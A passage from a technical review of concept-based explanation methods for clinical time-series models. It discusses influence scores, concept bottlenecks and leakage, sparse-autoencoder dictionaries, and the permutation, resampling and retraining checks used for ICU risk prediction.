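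*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) reports a similar problem in explanations based on single inputs. The model made a new prediction about circulatory failure every five minutes. In the two patients examined, gradient methods gave most of the weight to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones, and the explanations changed sharply between neighboring steps. Two patients is a small sample, and concept scores may be smoother, but a jump in an influence curve from one hour to the next does not necessarily mean that the patient changed.

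The influence score also doesn't explain why a risk rose. If the risk climbs from 10% to 90% and the logit sensitivity stays at 1, the influence score is 0.09 both before and after. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out that a sepsis risk of 50% is an improvement for a patient who was at 90% but a deterioration for one who was at 10%. They also warn that subtracting one prediction's explanation from another's is generally invalid, although it works for some methods.

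For single inputs, Hardt and colleagues add up gradients along a path from the old values to the new ones. At a temperature of 102°F, a slightly higher reading may hardly change the predicted risk, so the gradient there is close to zero. But a path from yesterday's 98°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the predicted risk may be much more sensitive to temperature. Mincu and colleagues suggest extending the influence score in this way, but their published scores don't use this extension.

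### A bedside display for one patient

Suppose a 68-year-old man is in intensive care after bowel surgery. He receives an antibiotic at hour 30, and it is now hour 72. The display shows these values for the concept "infection", all of them invented:

| Hour | Predicted AKI risk | Presence score | Change score (24 hours) | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 36 | 12% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
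| 48 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 72 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Each shaded band contains 95% of the scores from directions trained on shuffled labels. The presence score is above its band from hour 48 onward. The display has no curve for sex, because the analyst found no reliable direction for it.

| Curve | What a reader can say | What a reader cannot say |
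|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | The model's estimate rose from 4% to 97% in two days | Why it rose |
| Presence score | Since hour 48, the activations have pointed toward the "infection" direction more than chance would explain | He has an infection, or it began at hour 48 |
| Change score | Most of the movement toward the direction took place between hours 24 and 60 | The infection had cleared by hour 72 |
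| Influence score | At hour 48, a small push along the direction would have raised the predicted risk | Infection accounts for 25% of the risk, or treating it would protect his kidneys |
| No curve for sex | The search for a direction failed | The model ignores sex |

Every influence score in this example equals p(1 − p), so the logit sensitivity is 1 at every hour and the peak at hour 48 comes entirely from the risk curve. A doctor who first opens the display at hour 72 sees a 97% risk next to an influence score near zero and could easily conclude that infection no longer matters to the prediction. Mincu and colleagues suggest that both scores may work better at the time of an alert, when the risk crosses a decision threshold. With a 40% threshold, this patient's alert would come shortly before hour 48, when both scores can still register a change.

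## Explaining the model without hour-by-hour concept labels

The presence and influence scores both depend on a concept direction, and the direction depends on somebody's guess about which hours showed the concept. Noise-corrected losses keep that guess and try to allow for its errors. Other methods do without it:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method produces | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
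| Multiple-instance learning | One label per stay | A score for every hour | The high-scoring hours may show some other trait of the concept patients |
| Concepts calculated by rule | A formula and the measurements it needs | A model that predicts through named scores | The scores may carry extra information about the outcome |
| Discovered concepts | Patient records without concept labels | Recurring patterns in the activations | The names may not fit the patterns |

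### Labelling only the stay

Multiple-instance learning needs one label per stay, which is often all that a billing code provides. A stay is positive if the concept was present in at least one hour, and negative otherwise. A classifier scores each hour, and a pooling rule combines these scores into one score for the stay. Training adjusts the classifier until the stay scores match the stay labels.

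Suppose a patient has an infection in the third and fourth hours of a five-hour stay, and the classifier already gives those hours high scores. The table shows, with invented numbers, the weight each pooling rule gives each hour.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Stay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Max pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
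| Mean pooling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Attention pooling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Max pooling takes the highest hourly score. This fits the definition of a positive stay, but training then corrects only the hour with the highest score. The classifier can learn to recognize the most obvious hour of an infection and never learn the others, so it may be a poor guide to when the infection began or ended. Long stays also cause false alarms. If the classifier gives a high score to 1% of healthy hours, and these errors are independent, an uninfected patient has a 55% chance of at least one in 80 hours and an 89% chance in 216 hours. (Errors in neighboring hours tend to coincide, so the real figures would be lower.)

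Mean pooling is steadier, but it dilutes concepts that are present only briefly. Two clear hours of infection produce a stay score of only 0.42 here. In an 80-hour stay with a score of 0.1 in each of the remaining 78 hours, they would produce 0.12. Training also raises the scores of the patient's healthy hours, much as whole-trajectory labels do.

Attention pooling learns the weights, using a small extra network that computes them from the activations. The weights always add up to one, so they only rank an hour against the other hours of the same stay. A patient infected for all five hours might have a weight of 0.2 in each, and so might a patient who was never infected, so the hourly scores are a better guide to when a patient was infected.

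Attention pooling can also produce a concept direction. Suppose it averages the activations with weights α(t) and then applies a linear classifier with weights w and constant c. Because the attention weights add up to one,

w·[ Σₜ α(t)·a(t) ] + c = Σₜ α(t)·[ w·a(t) + c ].

Classifying the average activations therefore gives the same result as averaging the hourly classifications. The analyst can scale w to length one and use it to compute presence and influence scores, as with any other concept direction.

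Standard pooling ignores the order of the hours, so shuffling them would not change a stay's score. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) replaced it in *TimeMIL* with a transformer that also receives each time point's position, and they report better results than 26 other methods across 28 datasets. Those results are for labelling whole series, which a method can do correctly without finding the right time points. Their transformer also mixes information between time points, so it doesn't yield a single concept direction. For a recurrent AKI model, simpler pooling may be enough, because each hour's activations already reflect the order of earlier hours.

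Finding the right hours depends on both groups' hours looking alike apart from the hours with the concept, and we cannot test this assumption with stay labels. Suppose the infected patients are older than the controls, and a second classifier detects age and gives all five hours a score of 0.9. Its stay score is then 0.9 under every pooling rule, which is equal to the infection detector's score under max pooling and higher under mean and attention pooling. Training may well favor the age detector as a result.

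Matching the controls more closely would help. It would also help to split off the early part of a concept patient's stay, when the record shows that the infection had not begun, and use it as a separate negative stay. A detector that had learned age instead of infection would misclassify that stay.

Errors among the controls also matter, because if a control patient has an untreated infection, the infected hour is likely to have the highest score in the stay. Training with max pooling then lowers the score of the kind of hour the classifier should find.

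The network's memory can also blur the timing. If the network retains traces at hour 50 of an infection at hour 30, the classifier can match the stay label by flagging hour 50. If the network reads the record in both directions, the classifier could even match the label by flagging an hour before the infection.

### Concepts that a rule can calculate

Intensive care already has a set of concepts with a formula for each. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades six organ systems from 0, which is normal, to 4, which is the most severe. Yeo and colleagues used these thresholds when they programmed it:

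| Organ system | Measurement | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen inhaled | Below 400 | Below 100 |
| Blood clotting | Platelets, in thousands per microliter | Below 150 | Below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, in mg/dL | Above 1.2 | Above 12 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, and drugs that raise it | Below 70 mmHg | Depends on drug and dose |
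| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully awake | 14 or lower | 5 or lower |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, in mg/dL, or urine output | Above 1.2 | Above 5, or under 200 mL of urine a day |

A concept bottleneck model builds concepts like these into its prediction. The network first estimates the six organ scores, and a final step computes the predicted risk from those six numbers alone. One way to train it is to minimize

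outcome error + λ × (sum of the errors in the six organ scores),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on getting the organ scores right. Kumar and colleagues (2023) used organ-failure scores as intermediate outputs in this way. The formula provides a target for every hour, so nobody has to guess when a concept was present. A clinician can also change an intermediate score, say by lowering the liver score from 3 to 1, and see how the predicted risk responds.

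This only works for concepts with a formula. SOFA has no score for infection or drug toxicity, the concepts whose timing is hardest to recover. For an AKI model, the kidney score nearly duplicates the outcome, because creatinine also defines AKI. A formula can also mislead. Yeo and colleagues describe a patient who had low coma scores while receiving the sedatives midazolam and fentanyl, so the "brain failure" score may partly have measured the drugs' effects.

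A bottleneck is also a new model that explains its own predictions. To use one, a hospital that wants to understand its existing network would have to replace or modify that network.

The intermediate outputs could forecast organ failure instead of estimating its current level. *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026) describes a network that predicts the next day's SOFA score from MIMIC-IV records. The network found a meaningful signal, and the circulation score was the best indicator of both current severity and sudden deterioration. According to the paper, however, short input windows and the restriction to patients with complete data limit the network's clinical use. Patients with complete data are often those whom staff monitor most closely, so a bottleneck trained only on them might estimate the scores badly for everyone else.

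### When a concept score carries something else

The main weakness of concept bottlenecks is leakage. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) describe leakage as a failure in which supposedly interpretable concept values also carry information about the outcome label.

Suppose a bottleneck model predicts death, and two patients both have a true kidney score of 2. The network detects other signs that the first patient is likely to die, so it outputs a kidney score of 2.1 for that patient and 1.9 for the other. Both values round to 2, and an error of 0.1 adds very little to the training loss. But if the final step computes a logit of 20 × (kidney score − 2), the predicted risks are 88% and 12%. A clinician who saw a kidney score of 2 for both patients could not tell why their risks differ.

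Accurate concept scores therefore don't prove that the model uses the concepts to make its predictions. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would remove any extra information carried in their fractional parts. The analyst can also train the organ scores without the outcome, then freeze them before training the model to predict the outcome. Either step may make the predictions worse, because six organ scores leave out a lot of information about a patient.

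When a concept has a formula, the analyst can train the final step twice, once on the network's organ scores and once on the calculated ones, and compare how well the two versions predict the outcome. If the network's scores predict it much better, that suggests leakage. Some advantage could be legitimate, though, since the network may estimate an organ's current state better than a formula that reuses yesterday's blood test.

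### A dictionary with time windows

A third approach starts from the activations and looks for patterns that recur across patients. A sparse autoencoder approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z_K·p_K,

where b is a constant, each p is a direction in activation space, and nearly all the strengths z are zero for any given input. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a few entries reproduce the activations as closely as possible. This requires no concept labels.

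An ordinary dictionary entry has no duration and no fixed link to particular measurements, so a clinician may find it hard to interpret. Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder to give each entry both. They applied it to networks that read 48-hour intensive care records, 28,626 of them from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days. Each network had a separate set of activations for every measured variable in every hour. The method works as follows:

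1. For each of 1,280 dictionary entries, measure at every hour how strongly the activations point along the entry's direction. Each entry can draw on at most five variables in this step, and on three when it helps to reconstruct the activations.
2. Place up to four time windows, called islands, on the resulting curve. A window with center μ and width σ gives hour t the weight exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²). With a center at hour 24 and a width of three hours, the weight is 100% at hour 24, 61% at hour 27, 14% at hour 30 and 1% at hour 33.
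3. Keep 128 of the 5,120 possible windows for each patient, and train the dictionary to reconstruct the activations from those alone.
4. Freeze the dictionary. Train a separate selector to choose 64 windows that together reproduce the network's prediction for the patient.

All patients share the same dictionary, but the windows can fall at different hours in different patients. The dictionary describes what the network encodes, and the selector estimates which parts of that encoding influence the network's prediction.

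The last step is to name the dictionary entries. In the main dictionary, 479 entries were active in more than 1% of stays. For each one, Yeo and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 its three main variables, its association with death, and up to 20 example stays, and asked for a short clinical name. One entry, which combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, is named "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). The odds of death were about five times as high in stays where this entry was active.

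### What the tests of the dictionary measured

To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues altered the measurements that each method ranked highest and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger average change means the method found inputs the network relies on. They altered the measurements in three ways: replacing each with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable, replacing it with the variable's median, or deleting it. Each cell in the table gives the dictionary's result followed by the best result from any competing method.

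| Type of network | Nearest value | Median | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.092 / 0.100 | 0.197 / 0.191 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.086 | 0.071 / 0.069 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.099 / 0.098 | 0.118 / 0.143 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.038 / 0.071 | 0.074 / 0.100 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.015 / 0.106 | 0.067 / 0.252 |

Yeo and colleagues emphasize the nearest-value results, in which the dictionary leads for four of the five networks. They argue that this replacement is the most realistic, which is reasonable because a median may be an odd value for a particular patient. But the dictionary leads for only two networks with deletion and one with medians. They attribute the poor results on STraTS to a step that repeatedly averages its activations, erasing differences between variables and hours. When they changed that step, the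 dictionary's score on one task rose from 0.015 to 0.044.

These scores measure almost nothing about timing. When Yeo and colleagues removed the time windows from the dictionary for one network, faithfulness barely changed (from 0.149 to 0.145) and agreement with SOFA severity rose slightly. The windows could therefore be at the wrong hours without affecting either score much. The windows do make the entries easier to read, because without them each entry was active almost evenly across all 48 hours.

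The design also partly explains why the entries tend to combine clinically related variables. Yeo and colleagues sorted the variables into ten groups, such as kidneys and circulation, and penalized entries that mixed groups. At least two main variables came from the same group in 91.9% of entries with the penalty and 36.9% without it. Removing the penalty also raised faithfulness to 0.184. The grouping in the entries therefore doesn't show that the network itself organizes its activations by organ.

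Some groupings are odd even with the penalty. An entry for severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients in the data often had acidosis or by accident. An entry for stable blood pressure gives weight to a heart-failure marker that staff measured in none of the example stays. Another, for normal temperature, includes an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but so few patients had values for these that the entry in effect measures only temperature.

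Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. They agreed only modestly on individual names, and six names received a 2 from at least one clinician. A common complaint was that a name gave a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock due to a failing heart), when the entry's variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

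The ratings are encouraging but limited in scope. The clinicians judged whether each name was a fair summary of the same kind of evidence that the language model had used to write it. They did not check in new patients whether the entry was active in those with the condition and inactive in those without it.

Retraining only partly reproduces the dictionary entries. Yeo and colleagues trained the dictionary and selector three times from different random starting points and matched the entries between runs. The variable weights of matched entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.03 for random matches, and 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. But the correlation between how strongly matched entries were active in the same patients was only 0.41. An entry for kidney injury may therefore reappear with the same variables but be prominent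 in a somewhat different set of patients. Between different types of network, the correlation fell to 0.11 to 0.25.

When a language model judged which written explanation reasoned better about clinical concepts, the dictionary beat a gradient method by 33 comparisons to 15 with concept names, but only 24 to 23 without them. Yeo and colleagues then had a language model group the gradient method's top inputs into concepts for each patient, and this version beat the named dictionary 39 to 11. A fluent summary can therefore win such a comparison wherever its concepts come from, so readers' preferences are weak evidence that the network uses those concepts.

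### Other vocabularies learned from records

Abeywickrama and colleagues find concepts by looking for moments when a signal departs from what a forecasting network expected. Their system, ConceptTime, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next value x, then computes the surprise

s = ½ [ log σ² + (x − μ)²/σ² ].

Suppose the forecasting model predicts a heart rate of 80 and the next value is 95. The surprise is 6.1 if the forecast's standard deviation was 5, but only 3.2 if it was 15, because a less confident forecast allows for larger errors. ConceptTime cuts the series where surprise is high, describes each segment by how it compared with the forecasts, and clusters the segments into a small set of concepts, usually 8 to 32. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the sequence of concepts, and people can name the concepts afterwards.

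On a set of brain recordings, ConceptTime identified seizures with 98.4% accuracy, slightly better than every other method tested. On sleep recordings it reached 78.2%, while the best conventional model reached 85.9%. ConceptTime learns its vocabulary without outcome labels, which Abeywickrama and colleagues say makes it immune to leakage. That is mostly right, but they used accuracy on labelled validation data to choose the number of segments and the features that describe them.

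ConceptTime also measures how far each segment lies from the nearest concept. A large distance is a warning that the vocabulary does not cover the patient well. The other methods would benefit from a similar measure.

Hospital records would be a harder test because most of the features that Mincu and colleagues used are blank in any given hour, whereas the recordings have a value at every time step. Surprise is also better at detecting change than at detecting whether a concept is present. An infection that has been stable for two days may be entirely predictable, and a sudden change in the signal may reflect a new treatment instead of a new illness.

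In *Temporal Concept Tracing*, Badhon, Bozdag and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck for AKI that requires no concept labels. It learns short patterns, such as sudden physiological changes, from MIMIC-IV records. A gradient method then estimates when each risk factor becomes critical, and a medical language model writes the explanation. They report that it was faster than occlusion and LIME, another single-input method, and scored better on two measures of faithfulness. But without concept labels, an analyst has no correct values to compare with the intermediate outputs, and so could not run the leakage check described for the organ scores.

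*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applies ordinary sparse autoencoders to FlatASCEND, a network that generates sequences of patients' clinical events. In the input layer, 45.7% of the entries responded to a single type of event. Six layers later, an entry responded to about 30 types on average. One of these later entries combined high troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a high white cell count, and was the strongest single predictor of death.

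Only 21% of the entries reappeared when Sainsbury and colleagues retrained the autoencoders from different starting points, and they advise treating individual entries as illustrations. The dictionary also lost useful information. For predicting death from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV records, the network's original activations had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.836 for the dictionary entries. A simple count of events did better than the entries, at 0.864. An explanation based on these entries could therefore leave out some of the patient information in the network's activations. The loss was much smaller in a second intensive care dataset, where the activations had an AUROC of 0.880 and the entries 0.871.

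### Naming takes the place of labelling

A discovered dictionary removes the need to label hours, but someone has to decide what each entry means. Naming an entry wrongly affects the explanation for every patient in whom it is active, while a wrong label for one patient's hours affects a small part of the training data.

Names can easily cause confusion, as one of Yeo and colleagues' examples shows. In a patient who died, an entry named "Chronic Kidney Disease with Azotemia" (azotemia is a build-up of waste products in the blood) was active around hour 20, and "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" was active around hour 33. Yeo and colleagues describe this as early kidney decline followed by later injury. But chronic kidney disease develops over months or years, so a clinician who read the first name literally would think the patient had arrived with damaged kidneys. The two entries have nearly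 the same variables, and the activations alone don't show which reading is right.

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful way to check a name. They trained a network on the dated diagnoses of 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found 7,712 active entries. Of those with enough data to compare, 53% reappeared in at least two of three training runs. The naming problem is the same as with hourly records, although the timing problem differs because the diagnoses span decades.

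Their main idea is to compare an entry's context with the context that its diagnoses would have anyway. If an entry is active on several diagnoses, the expected rate of some other condition is

expected rate = Σ (share of the entry's activity on each diagnosis × usual rate of the condition with that diagnosis).

One entry is active almost entirely on diagnoses of acid reflux. Patients who also had stomach inflammation accounted for 99.6% of its activity, compared with the 31.2% the formula predicts. The entry therefore represents reflux together with stomach inflammation, so "reflux" would be an incomplete name. When Antal and colleagues inserted an earlier diagnosis of stomach inflammation into 128 records where the entry had been inactive, it became active in 98.4% of them.

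The same comparison would suit hospital concepts. Suppose an entry named "infection" is active mainly in hours when a patient receives vancomycin, and 40% of those hours include a fever. If 40% of all vancomycin hours in the data include a fever, the entry may only detect the drug. If the expected rate were 10%, the name "infection" would be more convincing. (These figures are invented.)

Antal and colleagues also found entries that represent how people record illness. One was active mainly on self-reported diagnoses dated July 1, the placeholder in the study's records when the true date is unknown. Moving those diagnoses to June 15 switched the entry off in every case, and moving other diagnoses to July 1 switched it on in 90.6% of cases. Someone who saw only the diagnoses and their dates might have named the entry after a summer illness. Hospital records also reflect routines, such as morning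 blood tests and notes written at shift changes, and a dictionary of hourly patterns could easily contain entries for them.

A discovered dictionary may also lack the concept a clinician cares about. If no entry seems to represent drug toxicity, the network may not use information about toxicity, or the dictionary may have split the concept among several entries or failed to capture it. An analyst with a specific question still needs examples of the concept, even if their timing is rough. For instance, a few dozen patients with antibiotic orders would be enough to see whether an entry named "infection" tends to become active around the time of the order, and whether it stays inactive in patients who received antibiotics only to prevent infection during surgery.

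## Checking that the direction is stable and specific to the concept

Concept directions can have misleading names, just as dictionary entries can. A direction learned from patients with antibiotic orders gets the name "infection" only because an analyst chose those patients to stand for infection. It might have come out differently with other patients or another copy of the network, or it might reliably represent something else. Each check catches a different failure:

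| Check | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels between patients | Chance could explain the direction | Any real difference between the groups could explain it |
| Resample the patients | There are too few examples | Wrong labels can also give a stable direction |
| Retrain the network | The finding belongs to one copy | Every copy may have learned the same false association |
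| Compare with other concepts | A related concept explains the activations better | A concept that nobody labelled may explain them better still |
| Change the estimator | The result depends on how the analyst computed the direction | Both estimators may share a bias |
| Change the concept in the record | The network does not respond to the concept | The altered record may be unrealistic |

### A plan before the first result

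An analyst who keeps adjusting the procedure until a concept appears, the risk that Mincu and colleagues warn about, has plenty to adjust. Three windows, three ways of using them, three layers and two control groups already make 54 versions. If there is no real effect and each version has a 5% chance of passing a test, 2.7 of them will pass on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 94%. (Versions that share patients are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.)

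This can happen without dishonesty. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, point out that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches their expectations, which creates a bias if it affects the choice of explanation. A clinician who expects infection to raise the predicted risk of AKI will probably look for a bug if the influence score is negative, but not if it is positive. An analyst may also be tempted to repeat a failed search, like the one for a sex direction. There are often fair reasons to doubt a failure, but the analyst can use them to justify any number of retries.

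The remedy is to write a plan before looking at any scores. For the infection concept, it would fix:

- the rules for choosing patients, controls and hours
- the layer and the method for learning the direction
- the statistical test, the number of shuffles and the threshold
- one concept that should pass, such as AKI itself, and one that should fail, such as an arbitrary split of the patient identifiers
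- the results that would make the analyst give up the name "infection"

Nobody knows the best window in advance, so some exploration is unavoidable. The analyst can set aside a third of the patients, explore freely with the rest, and then run the plan once on the third that was set aside. Following a plan does not fix a bad definition, however, and if the antibiotic rule mostly selects surgical patients, it will do so again in the final run.

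### Shuffling patients, not hours

A permutation test measures how well the same procedure performs when the labels are meaningless:

1. Learn the direction and record its accuracy on held-out patients.
2. Reassign the concept and control labels at random, moving each patient's hours together.
3. Repeat the entire analysis with these labels and record the accuracy again.
4. Do this M times, and count the runs, n, that match or beat the real accuracy.

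The p-value is then

p = (n + 1) / (M + 1).

*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) uses this formula with 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Each shuffled run repeats both the tuning of the model's settings and the final fit. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair, because only the real labels would benefit from tuning. Similarly, if an analyst picks the best of three layers for the real labels, each shuffled run should also use its own best layer.

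*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) points out that if the analyst tests the layers separately instead, the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of tests. With nine tests, a standard correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The smallest possible p-value after 100 shuffles is 0.0099, so no concept could pass, however clear its direction. With 200 shuffles, a concept could pass only if no shuffled run matched it.

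Step 2 shuffles whole patients because hours from one stay resemble each other. In an invented example, 60 patients have ten hours each, half the patients are in the concept group, and the correlation between hours of the same stay is 0.8. The groups differ on some activation by 0.2 standard deviations. If the analyst shuffles single hours, the typical chance difference is 0.08, so the observed difference looks significant (p ≈ 0.01). Shuffling patients raises the typical chance difference to 0.23, and the observed difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.4). Shuffling single hours always understates the typical chance difference when hours from the same stay are positively correlated.

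Studies with repeated measurements often permute data by subject. *A Probabilistic Disease Progression Model for Predicting Future Clinical Outcome* (2018) does this to respect the dependence between visits. *Fusion techniques of time frequency-based images to predict the outcome of rTMS* (2026), on a magnetic stimulation therapy for depression, shuffles labels at the patient level and reruns the complete analysis. It also explains that a t-test on its three cross-validation results would be inappropriate because three values are too few and are not independent, since each pair of runs shares training patients.

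Mincu and colleagues ran 1,000 permutations, ten for each of 100 resamplings, and required every accuracy measure to beat its shuffled distribution. They say only that they permuted the labels at random. If they moved labels between time steps instead of patients, their p-values are too small. Their matched design would allow a better test that swaps labels only within each matched pair, which would keep the shuffled groups as well balanced as the real ones.

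The directions from shuffled labels are also useful for testing influence scores. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* reports that even random directions produce non-zero influence, and that the t-test in TCAV underestimates how much such scores vary. The t-test's result also depends on the number of runs, which the analyst chooses. Because the runs reuse the same concept examples and the same network, adding more can make a tiny difference significant without adding any patients.

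### A real difference with the wrong name

A significant result shows that the groups' activations differ, but the difference may come from something other than the concept. For example, in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five networks pretrained on brain recordings. A linear classifier could tell from any network's activations which of two datasets a recording came from, with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the result clearly passes a permutation test. If all the patients with dementia had come from one dataset and all the controls from the other, the same classifier would have looked like a perfect dementia detector. The result also doesn't show which difference between the datasets the classifier detected, because they differ in equipment, population and diagnoses.

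The antibiotics direction, for example, has a p-value below 0.001. If the shuffling was sound, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the direction could still reflect other differences between the two groups of patients.

Zare also repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights, a check that concept studies could easily use. For REVE, one of the five networks, the untrained version did better than the pretrained one at separating normal recordings from those of patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia (0.667 against 0.570). Pretraining helped with detecting seizures (0.793 against 0.691), but the untrained version still achieved most of the performance above chance.

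Comparison with an untrained copy of the AKI network would be a useful test of the painkiller (NSAID) direction, which was 80% accurate in the network's first layer. A layer with random weights still carries drug entries forward from hour to hour, so the untrained copy might also reach 80%. That would show only that the inputs contain the information, not that the network learned to represent drug toxicity. If the copy scored much lower, training must have made the information easier to read from the layer.

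### Resampling the patients

A direction can pass the permutation test and still be imprecise. To measure the imprecision, the analyst can draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the chosen hours for each patient, learn the direction again, and repeat this a few hundred times. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions shows how much the direction depends on which patients were sampled.

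Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random control examples. In their experiments on images, text, tables, and images paired with text, the variance fell at roughly this rate for every method they used to learn the direction.

Their theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, which makes sense for photographs, where controls are plentiful and the question is how many to use. In hospital data, concept patients are usually the scarce group. For a difference of means with n concept patients and N controls, the variance in each activation is proportional to

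1/n + 1/N.

With the 81 concept patients and 80 controls that Mincu and colleagues used for AKI, this is 1/81 + 1/80 = 0.025, counting each patient once. Raising the number of controls to 800 cuts the second term by 90% but the total by only 45%, to 0.014, and no number of controls can bring the total below 1/81. It is therefore important to resample the concept patients as well as the controls.

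The TCAV score can be unstable even when the direction is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often stopped falling as N grew, and attribute this largely to inputs with sensitivities close to zero, whose signs stay random. Suppose six of ten patients have clearly positive sensitivities and the concept has no influence on the other four. If those four signs flip together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 1.0, no matter how precise the direction becomes.

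Averaging over s separate runs helps because the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting a fixed supply of controls into one difference of means if the goal is a stable direction, but dividing it among many runs of modest size and averaging the results if the goal is a stable TCAV score. In the example, the average over 25 independent runs would usually be within 0.08 of 0.8. That average would be stable, but it still wouldn't show that the concept has no influence on four of the ten patients.

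None of this corrects a systematic error. In the earlier example, where the concept was present in only a quarter of the positively labelled hours, the learned direction was 63 degrees from the true one. If each activation has a variance of 1 and each patient contributes one hour, resampling 50 patients per group would give directions scattered by about 10 degrees around that learned direction. With 5,000 per group and the same labelling error, the scatter would fall to about 1 degree but the directions would still be centred 63 degrees from the true one, so the extra data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong direction.

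### Retraining the network

Networks with the same design and training data can develop different internal representations because their starting weights and the order of training examples are random. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested whether TCAV results hold despite this variation. They used 84 heart recordings, each about a day long, and trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation in ten-second windows. Its AUROC on new patients was 0.976.

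They computed three concepts from the beat and rhythm annotations that came with the recordings: irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. They ran nine tests, looking for each concept at three depths in the network.

Irregular timing helps define atrial fibrillation, so the direction learned for irregular timing could be the direction for the diagnosis. Jennah and colleagues therefore relearned every direction using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their sign and significance. At the final depth, irregular timing changed from a negative to a positive influence and ectopic beats became significant. At the middle depth, distance from a rhythm change stopped being significant.

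They then trained four more copies of the network with the same data split and settings, and repeated the nine tests on each:

| Concept | Depth | Original copy | Copies positive / negative / not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | Positive | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | Negative | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reverses |
| Irregular timing | Final | Positive | 3 / 0 / 2 | Inconclusive |
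| Ectopic beats | Early | Positive | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | Negative | 3 / 2 / 0 | Reverses |
| Ectopic beats | Final | Positive | 4 / 0 / 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance from rhythm change | Early | Positive | 2 / 3 / 0 | Reverses |
| Distance from rhythm change | Middle | Not significant | 0 / 4 / 1 | Replicates |
| Distance from rhythm change | Final | Negative | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reverses |

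Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicating, four as reversing and two as inconclusive. But they require a replicating result to be significant in the same direction in all five copies, and one of the three, distance from a rhythm change at the middle depth, was not significant in the original copy. By their rule, only two results replicate and three are inconclusive.

The rule for reversals is much easier to meet, because one significant disagreement with the original copy is enough. Jennah and colleagues checked that requiring two disagreements would leave the same four reversals. According to their table, requiring three would leave only the reversals for ectopic beats at the middle depth and distance from a rhythm change at the early depth.

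They acknowledge that five copies of one small network can't establish how often this happens in general. But the individual tests didn't reveal it. For each test they drew 200 fresh samples of windows, and eight of the nine results were significant before the control for atrial fibrillation. Those samples came from the same recordings and went through the same network, so they measured only how much the choice of windows affected the results.

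The study also shows that precise labels don't guarantee a stable explanation. Four of the nine results reversed even though each label applied to just ten seconds of a recording, which is far finer than anything in a typical hospital record. The concept with the worst results, distance from a rhythm change, may be a special case. The network receives one window at a time, so it usually cannot detect a rhythm change several minutes away, and the direction must reflect whatever else differs in such windows.

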